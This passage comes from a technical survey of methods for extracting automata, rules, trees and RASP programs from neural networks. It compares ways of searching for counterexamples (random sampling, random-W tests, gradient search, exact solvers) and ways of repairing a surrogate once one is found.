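| 1.2 | simple recurrent | 8 | 0% |
| 1.6 | LSTM | 18 | 0.002% |
| 1.9 | simple recurrent | stopped after 200 rounds | 0.7% |
| 1.10 | GRU | stopped after 1,500 rounds | 1.5% |
| 1.1 | simple recurrent | 7,708 | 7.5% |

The transformer was tiny, with one layer and vectors of 12 numbers, and the top three teams all copied it without an error on the test set.

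An 18-state automaton disagreed with the LSTM in the third row on 2 of 100,000 strings, and ordinary testing gave no reason to refine it further. With stronger testing, Muškardin and colleagues found many counterexamples, and the automaton grew substantially. They suspect that the training language was regular and that the network had not learned it perfectly. If so, the 18 states describe the intended language, and the states added later describe the network's mistakes. Stronger testing also produced a ten-state DFA for network 1.2, although an eight-state DFA had matched that network on the whole test set.

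At the opposite extreme, the loop ran practically without end on Network 1.8, which classified proteins, and stopping it at different points gave equally accurate automata. The submitted surrogate was wrong on 32.7% of the test set. Two other teams and the organisers' baseline had almost the same error rate, as one would expect if they all gave nearly every protein the same answer.

For the ten networks that output probabilities, Muškardin and colleagues sorted the outputs into a few intervals and treated each interval as a symbol. The transformer in this group had eight layers and modelled natural-language data. Its surrogate had 1,412 states, the most in the group. Almost every string has a tiny probability, so even a poor surrogate has a tiny mean squared error. This surrogate's error was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and the organisers' baseline, which involved no search for counterexamples, had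 an error only about 1.4 times as large. This was the winners' smallest improvement over the baseline among the ten networks.

Surrogates can be much smaller if more error is acceptable. Baumgartner and Verwer (2024), in *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries*, extracted automata with 10 to 91 states from the same ten networks. Their automaton for the transformer had 38 states instead of 1,412, but its error was about 170 times as large.

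Their equivalence test was also lenient. They tried 10,000 random strings and counted a string as a counterexample only if the transformer's and the hypothesis's probabilities for it differed by more than 0.0001. The probabilities of all strings add up to at most 1, so fewer than 10,000 strings can have a probability above 0.0001. With this transformer's 33 symbols, there are 35,937 strings of length three alone. A hypothesis therefore passes on most strings if it also gives them a very small probability, even if that probability is off by a large factor.

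### Brackets and the forced "no"

To handle nesting of any depth, da Silva and Yovine turn strings into trees. Each opening bracket becomes a node with two branches, one for the brackets' contents and one for the matching closing bracket and whatever follows it. A *tree automaton* works from the leaves to the root and assigns each node a state that depends on its symbol and the states of its branches.

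Some trees do not follow this pattern. A tree missing the branch with the closing bracket, for example, may spell out an unbalanced string such as "(()". The 2021 method of Barbot and colleagues answers "no" for all these irregular trees. Da Silva and Yovine's version instead runs the network on any ill-formed string and gives the learner the network's answer. It also replaces the older method's search through hidden states with random sampling of trees, so it works on transformers.

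They compared the two policies on three targets that accept some ill-formed strings. During the runs with a forced "no", a separate detector recorded the target's real answers but kept them from the learner:

| Target | Ill-formed strings | States | Membership queries | Ill-formed strings tried | Accepted by target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every string | forced "no" | 2 | 1,117 | 684 | 684 |
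| Accepts every string | real answer | 21 | 45,051 | 33,478 | 33,478 |
| Balanced brackets, with or without an extra ")" in front | forced "no" | 2 | 1,209 | 708 | 134 |
| Balanced brackets, with or without an extra ")" in front | real answer | 12 | 13,491 | 8,576 | 1,777 |
| Transformer trained on balanced brackets | forced "no" | 2 | 136 | 78 | 33 |
| Transformer trained on balanced brackets | real answer | 53 | 13,594 | 12,001 | 9,535 |

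With a forced "no", the loop extracted a perfect two-rule grammar for balanced brackets from a transformer that accepts many unbalanced strings. If the only symbols are "(" and ")", every well-formed string belongs to the language, so the learner used the network's answer only where the correct answer was "yes". The loop would have extracted the same grammar from a network that accepted every string.

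The random sampling did not detect the problem because it also used the forced answers. Its PAC guarantee therefore applies to the network combined with the rule that ill-formed strings get a "no", not to the network alone.

Part of the growth from 2 to 53 states comes from how Da Silva and Yovine label irregular trees, rather than from the transformer's behaviour. Even for a target that accepts everything, the simplest kind possible, the automaton grew to 21 states. They still force a "no" on irregular trees that spell out a well-formed string, because a regular tree already records the answer for that string. If the network accepts everything, an irregular tree that spells out some number of opening brackets followed by some number of closing ones gets a "no" when the two numbers are equal and a "yes" otherwise. A finite tree automaton cannot make that distinction at every size, so better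 testing would keep adding states.

When a target rejects all ill-formed strings, the two policies give identical results. Da Silva and Yovine confirmed this on 15 bracketed languages, where the targets accepted none of the 24,228 ill-formed strings tested. On all 18 targets, the grammars from the two policies also agreed on every well-formed string in a random sample. So the older method is accurate about well-formed strings, and its grammar is misleading only when someone takes it to describe everything the network accepts.

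### Narrow slices of a language model

Researchers have restricted the choices of pretrained language models so that a small surrogate can describe their behavior. Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Constrained LLM through PDFA-Learning*, paired GPT-2 with a guiding automaton that allows only certain symbols at each step. They kept the two most likely of these symbols and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. From this restricted model they learned a *probabilistic automaton*, which has a probability for each possible next symbol in each state. Their algorithm saves time by never querying continuations with probability zero. It tests each hypothesis automaton on strings drawn by random walks through that automaton.

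In one experiment, GPT-2 completed "The man was trained in" and "The woman was trained in" with one of ten fields of study. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, has a setting that puts a space in front of a word. With the space, "medicine" is a single token, and without it the word becomes "med", "ic" and "ine". These are the probabilities in the learned automaton:

| Sentence | With space | Without space |
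|---|---|---|
| The man was trained in | medicine 0.57, engineering 0.43 | art 0.72, math 0.28 |
| The woman was trained in | medicine 0.65, business 0.35 | art 0.80, engineering 0.20 |

Someone looking for gender bias would draw different conclusions from the two columns, because engineering appears only for the man when the space is present and only for the woman when it is absent. The rescaling also hides the words' original probabilities. If GPT-2 gave medicine a probability of 0.004 and engineering 0.003, the automaton would still show 0.57 and 0.43.

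The automata can reproduce such a slice well when the alphabet is small. Carrasco and colleagues had GPT-2 write 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1 using only the ten digits, and drew another 10,000 from an automaton learned in 30 seconds. Standard statistical tests found no significant difference between the two sets. They then allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens and gave the learner 300 seconds. The two sets still matched when the numbers were sorted into ten equal ranges, but differed highly significantly when they were sorted into 20.

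Blum, Koudijs, Ozaki and Touileb, cited by Adriaensen and Maene, also used queries to learn *Horn rules* from BERT-type language models. A Horn rule has any number of conditions and at most one conclusion, as in "if the person is a nurse, then the pronoun is 'she'". This restriction makes learning from membership and equivalence queries efficient, but it limits what the rules can express. "The pronoun is 'he' or 'she'" is not a Horn rule, because it has two alternative conclusions. Horn rules can prevent both pronouns from appearing together, but if they allow "he" alone and "she" alone, they must also allow a sentence with neither.

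For this reason Blum and colleagues aim for the *Horn envelope*, the tightest set of Horn rules satisfied by every input the model accepts. Even a perfect envelope can allow inputs that the model rejects. Like TREPAC's trees, the rules describe only how a few listed attributes go together with a pronoun in the model's predictions.

### Programs without a counterexample loop

An automaton may be the wrong kind of surrogate for a transformer. In 2021 Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, a small programming language with operations that resemble a transformer's: selecting positions, averaging information over them, and applying a function at each position separately. A later version, C-RASP, works with counts. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) gives a four-rule C-RASP program for balanced brackets of any depth, a language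 that no DFA can recognise. No C-RASP program can express parity, although a DFA needs only two states for it. Parity is also the language that the transformers in both 2024 experiments failed to learn.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract programs from small GPT-2-style transformers without using counterexamples. They first rewrite the whole network as a program in D-RASP, their own dialect of RASP. A transformer adds the outputs of its layers together, so they can give each path through the network its own variable and record how the variables combine. The translation is exact if *layer normalisation*, a step that rescales the activations, can be replaced by a fixed linear operation.

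The exact program is too long to read. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, it has 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues therefore prune it. They attach an adjustable gate to each connection and train the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the program's predictions close to the network's. They also try to replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "select the positions with the same token". This reduces the program for the most frequent character to three lines.

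Another program, for brackets nested up to four deep, has four lines. It computes the shares of "(", ")" and the start marker among the symbols so far. It allows another "(" if the share of "(" minus the share of ")" is less than four times the share of the marker. The marker occurs once, so this means that fewer than four brackets are open. The program allows a ")" if there are more "(" than ")", and lets the string end if the two counts are equal.

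Huang and colleagues call a program faithful if it matches the network on at least 90% of random test inputs of up to 150 symbols. They extracted faithful programs for all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of the 14 formal languages where the network also worked on inputs longer than those it was trained on. They extracted none from networks that failed on longer inputs. This fits their view that a network contains a short program only if it works on longer inputs.

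The 90% threshold is stricter than 90% agreement on individual predictions, because a match requires the same prediction at every scored position in the string. If mistakes at different positions were independent, 90% agreement on strings with 150 predictions would mean more than 99.9% agreement per prediction. Still, a program that only just qualifies is wrong somewhere on one input in ten, so finding a counterexample would take ten random inputs on average.

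A counterexample loop could therefore start easily here, and it would have an unusual advantage in making repairs because the exact program still contains everything that the pruning removed. Putting parts back would eventually correct any counterexample, so this is the realizable case as long as the program may be any length. However, the only program guaranteed to be correct may have 16 million lines. It would be useful to know how many lines it takes to get from 90% to 99.9%, and whether the added lines describe general behaviour or single exceptions.

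A targeted search would be more useful once random inputs stopped producing counterexamples. In the bracket program, one extra open bracket in a 150-symbol string changes the shares by less than 1%. Strings at the depth limit, or one bracket away from it, would be natural places to look for disagreements.

The work of Jiang and colleagues suggests another kind of oracle. They translate C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, so that existing model checkers can test whether two programs accept the same strings. A model checker could in principle compare the program that exactly translates a trained transformer with the pruned version. Two serious obstacles are that the exact translation is enormous and that D-RASP coincides with C-RASP only if it rounds its numbers and doesn't use positions. In addition, no algorithm can decide whether two programs accept the same strings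 for all C-RASP programs, since it is impossible in general to decide even whether one program accepts any string.

### Weighted automata and the cost of finding one

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, published a theoretical route from transformers back to automata in October 2026. They start with a transformer that has a single attention layer and show that a recurrent network can compute the same attention. To average a list of vectors with weights, it is enough to go through the list once and keep the total weight and the average so far. (As printed, their construction divides by the total weight twice, but leaving out the last division corrects it.)

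The weights depend on the last symbol of the string, which a recurrent network has not yet received when it processes the earlier ones. The network can handle this by keeping a separate total and average for every symbol that might come last. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this makes the hidden state 50,000 times as large.

The second step turns the recurrent network into a weighted automaton by spectral learning. It factors a table of outputs with prefixes as rows and suffixes as columns, as in L\*, but the table has a fixed size and the method uses no counterexamples. Agarwal and colleagues limit prefixes and suffixes to a maximum length θ. They guarantee an exact match on strings of up to θ symbols if the automaton has enough states, and otherwise they bound the error.

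An exact match at every length is often impossible. Suppose a transformer outputs the share of a's in a string, which requires only an equal-weight average. If the string contains one a, the output is 1 divided by the length, so adding more copies of another symbol gives 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. A finite weighted automaton's outputs on these strings must follow a linear recurrence, in which each value is a fixed combination of a set number of earlier ones. This sequence follows no such recurrence, so every finite weighted automaton eventually gives a wrong output. The bracket program of Huang and colleagues uses shares of this kind.

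The main practical obstacle is the size of the table, which needs a row and a column for every string of up to θ symbols. With two symbols and θ = 10, it has 2,047 rows and about 4.2 million cells, which is manageable. With 50,000 tokens and θ = 2, it has about 2.5 billion rows and 6 × 10¹⁸ cells, and it still provides no guarantee about strings of more than two tokens. Agarwal and colleagues say that the table's size kept them from implementing the method and testing it on real transformers.

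## Which search should supply the counterexamples?

No search has worked best in every experiment so far. Searching through a network's internal states worked better than trying random strings on the email network, but on Parity it missed disagreements that random strings would almost certainly have found. The choice depends on how much access one has to the network and what one wants to conclude if the search finds no counterexample.

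### Random sampling

Angluin suggested random sampling with human experts in mind, who cannot be expected to know whether a hypothesis is right in every case. The oracle draws inputs from a fixed distribution D until one exposes a disagreement or the sample runs out. Da Silva and Yovine use this sample size for the i-th equivalence query:

n(i) = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first query needs 369 samples and the tenth needs 993.

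The sample has to grow because every query is another chance to accept a bad hypothesis. By the argument given for TREPAC, a hypothesis that disagrees with the network on more than a fraction ε of inputs passes n independent samples with probability below e^(−εn). Substituting n(i) for n gives δ/2ⁱ, so the risks at successive queries are at most δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on, and their sum is at most δ however long the loop runs.

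With a fixed sample of 300, each query would have about a 5% risk of accepting a hypothesis that is wrong on slightly more than 1% of inputs. If the loop proposed ten such hypotheses in a row, the chance of accepting one of them would be about 40%.

Halving the allowed risk at each query is simple, but in a long run it takes many samples, about 7,200 for the hundredth query. Allowing a risk of δ/(i(i + 1)) at the i-th query also keeps the total risk at δ, and takes only about 1,200 samples for the hundredth query.

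The guarantee holds only for the distribution D. Da Silva and Yovine draw trees uniformly, so their ε is a share of trees, not of strings, because many different trees can produce the same ill-formed string. If disagreements have probability p under D, finding one takes 1/p draws on average, so rare disagreements are slow to find.

### Tests built from the hypothesis

Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, describes a 2022 comparison in which L\* extracted automata from recurrent networks with three oracles: random sampling on the schedule above, the partition-based search of Weiss and colleagues, and the *random-W method*. The random-W method keeps the W-method's prefixes and suffixes but puts random symbols between them, so it can start from states that purely random strings rarely reach.

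The networks had two hidden layers of 50 units and made no mistakes on their training and validation data, which came from the Tomita grammars. Each extraction had 500 seconds. The table gives the number of states in the final automaton, with the number of counterexamples in brackets:

| Tomita grammar | Partition-based search | Random sampling | Random-W tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (1) | 25 (4) | 46 (11) |
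| 2 | 3 (2) | 8 (3) | 44 (11) |
| 3 | 5 (3) | 5 (3) | 3,945 (85) |
| 4 | 4 (1) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) |
| 5 | 5 (3) | 32 (6) | 4,953 (115) |
| 6 | 11,975 (67) | 318 (6) | 15,084 (121) |
| 7 | 2 (1) | 5 (1) | 33 (7) |

The random-W tests found at least as many counterexamples as the other oracles on every grammar. The partition-based search did worst on grammar 7, where it stopped at two states although the language needs five.

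Muškardin treats the largest automaton as the most accurate one. Size shows how many real disagreements an oracle has found, but it is a poor guide to how common they are. In a separate run on grammar 3, both random sampling and random-W testing soon reached the correct five-state automaton for the language. Random sampling then needed 33,929 strings to find an input on which the network differed from it, and random-W testing needed 1,428. (With the stated settings of ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the third query would have ended after 6,685 strings, so this run must have allowed more.) The five-state automaton therefore probably disagreed with the network on only about one in tens of thousands of random strings. The thousands of extra states in the table describe disagreements of this kind.

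After the first such counterexample, the random-W tests usually needed only about a dozen attempts to find the next one. The refined hypothesis had states in the region where the network goes wrong, and new tests could start from those states.

Muškardin also showed directly that these tests could refute automata that another oracle had accepted. The networks in this experiment had learned balanced parentheses with letters in between. The partition-based search found two counterexamples and then accepted a hypothesis that random-W tests refuted within five seconds. Random sampling also stopped after two counterexamples, and it took an average of 166 random-W tests to refute the automaton it had accepted. As in the earlier parentheses experiment, the PAC guarantee may still have held.

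A simple change made the tests faster still. The *transition-focus* oracle walks through the hypothesis and mostly chooses symbols that change its state, which here are the parentheses and not the letters. This oracle refuted the automaton from random sampling within 14 tests each time.

Muškardin chose these runs as representative, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. That pattern is expected, because the random-W method uses what the loop has already learned, whereas random sampling ignores it.

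These tests, like TREPAN's targeted queries, do not come from a fixed distribution, so passing them gives no PAC guarantee. But one can use the guided tests until they stop finding counterexamples, then test the surviving hypothesis on a fresh random sample. Only these random checks count towards i in the schedule.

### Gradient search inside a leaf

A network that takes a fixed list of features has no states to start from, but it usually has a gradient, which shows how to change an input so that a given score rises fastest. A decision tree has no useful gradient, because its output stays constant and then jumps. The way around this is to search one leaf at a time. Inside a leaf the tree always predicts the same class c, so only the network's scores vary, and the search can maximise the margin

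m(x) = (network's highest score for any other class) − (network's score for c).

Any x in the leaf with m(x) > 0 is a counterexample. The leaf is a box, so if a step takes a feature past one of the leaf's limits, the search resets the feature to that limit. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (2026) also searches leaf by leaf, but for changes to an optimisation problem that would make a desired solution optimal. It solves one problem for each promising leaf of a tree and returns the best result.

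A small network from Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, shows how the search can succeed or fail. It has two inputs between 0 and 1 and two *ReLU* neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Its first output is y:

h₁ = max(0, −2x₁ + x₂ + 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ + 1)

y = 2h₁ − h₂ + 2

Suppose the network approves an input when y > 0, and the surrogate, a tree with one split, approves when x₁ < 0.6. They agree on 96% of inputs. The disagreements fill a triangle with corners at (0.6, 0), (0.6, 0.2) and (1, 0), where the network approves and the tree rejects.

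A search that starts at (0.9, 0.2) in the "reject" leaf begins with y = −0.3. The gradient there is (−1, −2), so the search lowers both inputs and reaches a counterexample at (0.8, 0), where y = 0.2. If it starts at (0.7, 0.9) instead, the gradient is (−5, 0), so only x₁ changes. The search moves to the edge of the leaf at (0.6, 0.9), where y is exactly 0, and gets stuck.

With small steps, the search reaches a counterexample from 60% of random starting points in this leaf, whereas a single random draw from the leaf is a counterexample only 10% of the time. Each search runs the network several times, but its advantage over random draws usually grows as disagreements become rarer. Restarting from other points makes the search less likely to miss a counterexample but doesn't guarantee finding one, because every starting point may lead to a point that isn't a counterexample.

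Evolutionary search maximises the same margin without a gradient. It maintains a set of inputs in the leaf, randomly changes some of their features, and keeps the inputs with the highest margins. This suits features such as occupation, whose values have no order, and networks whose weights are secret. It still requires the network's scores, because inputs can't be ranked by how close they are to a disagreement if the network returns only a class.

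### Solving for a counterexample

An exact search expresses the question as constraints and gives them to a solver. Eleftheriadis and colleagues use *SMT solvers*, programs that look for values satisfying a formula of logic and arithmetic. For a ReLU neuron with input z and output h, the formula requires that either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z < 0 and h = 0. It also requires the two models to give different outputs. If the solver finds values that satisfy the whole formula, they contain a counterexample. If it proves that there are none, the models are equivalent. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) similarly describes network verification in general as a search for a violation, which proves that the property holds if it finds none.

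Eleftheriadis and colleagues compare two networks, so they have to encode both. A leaf of a tree is much simpler to encode because it only sets limits on the inputs.

One can also use *mixed-integer linear programming*, which allows only linear constraints but lets some variables take whole values only. An extra variable a, either 0 or 1, then records whether the neuron is on. In the example, the first neuron's input z₁ lies between −1 and 2, so these constraints are enough:

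h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ z₁, h₁ ≤ 2a, h₁ ≤ z₁ + 1 − a.

With a = 1 they force h₁ = z₁, and with a = 0 they force h₁ = 0.

This example is small enough to solve by hand. The second neuron's input is always at least 1, so that neuron is always on, and only the first one needs two cases:

| Leaf | First neuron on | First neuron off |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ 0.6, tree rejects | y = 3 − 5x₁, which is never above 0 | y = 1 − x₁ − 2x₂, which reaches 0.4 at (0.6, 0) |
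| x₁ < 0.6, tree approves | y = 3 − 5x₁, which is always above 0 | x₂ < 2x₁ − 1, so y is above 3 − 5x₁ and therefore above 0 |

The search finds a counterexample in the first leaf and proves that the second leaf is right everywhere. None of the other searches could have given that proof.

Checking every case soon becomes impossible, since k neurons that can each be on or off give up to 2ᵏ cases. Verifiers therefore start with a quick estimate of the range of outputs. In the "approve" leaf, h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 1 and 3.6, so y cannot be below −1.6. This bound does not prove that y > 0, although that is true throughout the leaf. The estimate is too loose because it combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, and no input produces both. Gallant's rule checker rejected some true rules for the same reason.

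*Branch and bound* tightens such estimates. If the estimate allows a violation, the verifier runs the network on the input where the violation would occur. If the violation is not real, the verifier splits the problem in two, for example by whether one neuron is on or off, and estimates each half again. The oracle thus runs a loop much like the one Clarke and colleagues described for chip designs.

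*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses branch and bound to check whether two similar inputs can get very different outputs from the same network. The method splits on the difference between a neuron's values in the two runs, and on 817 problems this solved more instances than splitting on single neurons. The task is close to equivalence checking, which also compares two computations. The method is incomplete, so it can fail to prove a property that is true.

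### How far exact search reaches

In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) proves that deciding whether a set of if-then rules holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. Each leaf of a tree is such a rule, so the result covers trees too. It also covers m-of-n rules and rules under which an output rises with certain inputs.

The proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, where each clause offers three alternatives. Wurm turns any such list into a network:

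1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and two neurons show how clearly it is true or false. At most one of them is above zero.
2. Each clause becomes a value that adds up its three alternatives and stops at 1.
3. The output is the sum of the q clause values minus (q − 1), or 0 if that is negative. It reaches 1 only if every clause value is 1.

The rule "for all inputs between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" therefore holds exactly when the 3SAT problem has no solution. A method that checked every such rule in polynomial time would solve 3SAT in polynomial time, which would mean P = NP.

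A false rule always has a short refutation, because specifying which neurons are on leaves only linear inequalities, which are easy to solve. A true rule may have no short proof, so the last equivalence query in a refinement loop, which has no counterexample to find, can be far harder than all the earlier ones.

Wurm also shows that no finite set of if-then or m-of-n rules can exactly determine a ReLU network's numerical outputs unless the network is constant. If the output varies anywhere, one can change it slightly inside a small box of inputs without breaking any rule. This matters for surrogates of regression networks, whereas a surrogate of a classifier only has to reproduce the classes.

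A search that is hard in the worst case may still succeed on ordinary problems. Vidal and Ferry report that mixed-integer solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware. But if the number of cases doubles with each neuron, a millionfold speed-up lets a solver handle only about 20 more neurons in the same time.

Exact comparison works on small networks but struggles on slightly larger ones. Eleftheriadis and colleagues could not scale their encoding to the usual networks for MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. *VeryDiff*, the tool in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), proves equivalence on MNIST problems, but only for regions around given images. It tracks the difference between two networks layer by layer, which lets it cover larger regions when the outputs only have to be numerically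 close. But tracking the difference slows it down when the top class has to match, which is the requirement for a surrogate of a classifier. *Revisiting Differential Verification* argues that this limitation is fundamental.

*SimCert* (2026) compares a network with its compressed version. It notes that basic mixed-integer solvers scale so poorly on this task that one team spread the work over computing clusters. It offers a probabilistic certificate instead.

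An exact answer also applies only to the network as encoded. Most solvers cannot handle exponentials, so Eleftheriadis and colleagues replace smooth activation functions with piecewise-linear approximations. Real networks also round their numbers, which the usual encodings ignore. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests verifiers that check the program code itself, including rounding. The verifiers did fairly well on single layers and activation functions, but solved fewer than 10% of the problems on whole networks. Every counterexample the solver returns is therefore worth checking on the real network, which takes one query. Checking a proof that no counterexample exists is harder.

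Small networks that take tabular data are the best suited to exact search. A ReLU network with 40 hidden units, the largest size in Craven and Shavlik's experiments, has at most 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) patterns of on and off units. A solver can usually rule out most of these in large groups, and the feature bounds that define a leaf fix many units as on or off before the search begins.

### When both models are readable

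Exact search is easy if neither model is a network. Wei and colleagues show how to compute the maximum deviation between two decision trees. Each tree's prediction is constant within a leaf, so they only need to compare predictions for each pair of overlapping leaves. Trees with 15 and 20 leaves need at most 300 comparisons, whatever the number of features.

The method extends to *additive models*, which sum one contribution per feature. Within a leaf of the tree, the largest sum is found by maximizing each feature's contribution separately, and the smallest by minimizing each one. These two calculations per leaf give the exact maximum deviation. For large collections of trees, Wei and colleagues obtain upper and lower bounds on the maximum deviation that tighten as the search continues.

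None of this helps much if one of the models is a black box. Wei and colleagues find that the guarantee is then no better than with two black boxes, even if the other model is readable. Searching by queries can be slow even with two readable models, if their outputs vary within each region. When the outputs change at a bounded rate, Wei and colleagues' bound on how far the search falls short of the true maximum shrinks like q^(−1/(d + 2)) for q queries and d features. With ten features, halving the bound takes 4,096 times as many queries.

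But a loop can still use exact comparison between trees. If it fits two surrogate trees to the same network, at least one of them must disagree with the network on any input where they predict different classes. Finding such an input takes a few hundred comparisons, and a single query to the network shows which tree is wrong. If the trees match everywhere, they may still share mistakes.

### Which counterexample to return

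Angluin's definition lets the oracle return any counterexample, and the learner must succeed whichever one it gets. If L\* runs to completion on a regular target, the choice of counterexamples therefore cannot change the final automaton. It does change the intermediate hypotheses, one of which becomes the result if the loop runs out of time.

Short counterexamples are the natural choice for automata, since long ones made L\* stall or produce huge tables in the experiments of Weiss and colleagues. Sorting each batch of tests by length before running it is an easy way to favour short ones. Muškardin does this when learning machines with random outputs, and thinks it is one reason why the algorithm needed far fewer queries than an earlier one. But an oracle that tests only short strings will miss a network that fails only on long ones, as happened with Parity.

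Random sampling tends to return typical counterexamples, because the first disagreement it finds is drawn from all disagreements in proportion to their probability under D. The loop is therefore likely to repair common errors first. Random choice also solved the learner's problem in the hostile-oracle example from Braverman and colleagues.

Exact and gradient searches tend to return the input with the largest deviation. One advantage is that the network classifies this input by a large margin, so nearby inputs probably get the same class and rounding is unlikely to change it.

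The disadvantage is that the largest deviation often occurs at an unusual input. Wei and colleagues compared a tree for mortgage approval with an additive model. Among real applicants in the test set, the largest deviation in one direction was for someone with an income of $77,000 and a property worth $415,000. When they extended the search slightly beyond real applicants, the largest deviation was at the edge of the leaf, with an income of at most $28,500 and a property worth $120,000.

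Such inputs can still be useful to an auditor. On an income dataset, the same method revealed a strange dip in an additive model's curve for capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759, which Wei and colleagues suspect is an artefact.

However, a corner can be a poor counterexample for improving the next hypothesis. In the ReLU example, the largest deviation is at (0.6, 0), on the tree's threshold. A tree learner can fit this counterexample by moving the threshold from 0.6 to 0.61. That corrects a thin slice of the triangle but misclassifies a taller slice above it, so fidelity falls from 96% to about 95.4%. A counterexample from inside the triangle, such as (0.8, 0.05), is more helpful. If the data also contain a rejected input such as (0.7, 0.5), no threshold on x₁ alone can fit both, so the learner has to add the missing split on x₂.

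This suggests using the largest deviation mainly to decide which leaf to work on, then sampling inside that leaf for counterexamples to learn from. It also helps to restrict the search to the neighbourhood of real data, as Wei and colleagues do, if that neighbourhood is small.

### The searches compared

For most networks, it makes sense to start with the searches that need the least compute. Random samples and guided tests find the common disagreements, and gradient search can then look for rarer ones in each leaf. An exact solver is best kept for leaves where the other searches have found nothing. It can be worth running even if it finishes only some of these leaves, because a leaf it proves correct needs no more searching until a repair changes it. A final random sample puts a limit on the error in the remaining leaves.

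| Search | What it needs | What it tends to find | What finding nothing proves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Outputs and a distribution | Common disagreements | A PAC guarantee for that distribution | About 1/p runs for disagreements with probability p |
| Random-W tests | Outputs and an automaton as hypothesis | Disagreements a short way beyond known states | Nothing definite (the full W-method proves equivalence if its limit on extra states holds) | Often a few hundred tests, but sometimes thousands |
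| Partition-based search | Hidden states | Short strings | That the hypothesis agrees with a coarse model of the network | Little time, but it can stop far too early |
| Gradient search | Gradients of the network | Large margins in the leaf searched | Nothing definite | Several runs for each starting point |
| Evolutionary search | The network's scores | Large margins in the leaf searched | Nothing definite | Many runs |
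| Exact solver | Weights and activations it can encode | Any disagreement, or the largest | Equality on the region encoded | Up to 2ᵏ cases for k undecided neurons |

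## Should a counterexample be patched locally or trigger a refit?

A counterexample shows that the hypothesis is wrong at one input, but not how far the error extends. Two examples, each with a single input x spread evenly between 0 and 1, show why the extent of the error matters for the repair.

In the first example, the network outputs "yes" above 0.50, and the surrogate, a tree with two leaves, outputs "yes" above 0.60. They disagree on 10% of inputs, and the search returns 0.55 as a counterexample. A local patch that outputs "yes" between 0.54 and 0.56 adds two leaves to the tree, which still disagrees with the network on 8% of inputs. A refit can do much better. Suppose the tree learner chose 0.60 because it is halfway between the highest known "no", at 0.44, and the lowest known "yes", at 0.76. Adding 0.55 to the data moves the halfway point to 0.495 and reduces the disagreement to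 0.5% of inputs.

In the second example, the surrogate's threshold of 0.50 is correct, but the network also outputs "yes" between 0.30 and 0.32. The search returns 0.31 as a counterexample. A patch of the same width as before, from 0.30 to 0.32, removes the whole disagreement. A refit limited to two leaves keeps the disagreement, because lowering the threshold to 0.30 would correct 2% of the inputs but misclassify another 18%.

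| Cause of the disagreement | Before repair | After the patch | After a two-leaf refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| True exception | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |

The counterexample alone isn't enough to tell which case applies, but a few more membership queries usually are. In the first example, every query between 0.55 and the tree's threshold returns "yes", so the threshold is in the wrong place. In the second, most queries between 0.31 and 0.50 return "no", so the disagreement is isolated. Locating a boundary also takes few queries. Binary search between 0.44 and 0.55 finds the network's threshold to within 0.001 in seven queries.

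L\* largely avoids the choice between patching and refitting, because the state it adds for a counterexample also changes the paths of many other strings through the automaton. Rules and trees don't have that advantage.

### Exceptions attached to the rule that misfired

*Ripple-down rules* are a purely local method. They grew out of the trouble pathologists and engineers had maintaining an early medical expert system (Richards, *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, 2009). When the system reaches a wrong conclusion, an expert attaches an exception to the rule that produced it. In the method's pure form, nobody deletes or edits a rule. The system stores each rule with the case that prompted it, called its *cornerstone case*, and a new exception must include a condition that separates the new case from the cornerstone case.

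In one of Richards's examples, a system has the rule "if it croaks, it is a frog", prompted by a particular frog, and is then given a toad that also croaks. The expert picks a difference between the two, such as the toad's short back legs, and adds an exception to the frog rule based on it. The system now classifies both animals correctly, and animals that don't croak never reach the exception. But the system would now label a short-legged frog as a toad, even though the old rule got it right, because it stored only the frog that prompted the rule.

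A source network that replaces the expert can supply the correct class but not the distinguishing feature. *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, by Kang, Preston and Compton, tested how much the choice of feature matters with simulated experts of varying skill. It compared the patched rules with Induct, a rule learner retrained on all the cases seen so far. The data were chess positions, medical reports and tic-tac-toe boards, each in nine random orders.

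Patching made about as many errors on test cases as retraining, except when the simulated expert chose conditions at random. On the chess data, patching made fewer errors at first, but Induct caught up once it had seen about 40% of the data. After many cases, retraining was marginally better. The comparison somewhat favours patching, because the simulated experts took their conditions from rules learned on the whole dataset, including the test cases. Still, it suggests that patches can generalise well if somebody chooses good conditions. For a network, queries can help choose them, as in Craven and Shavlik's 1994 rule method.

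### Incremental trees

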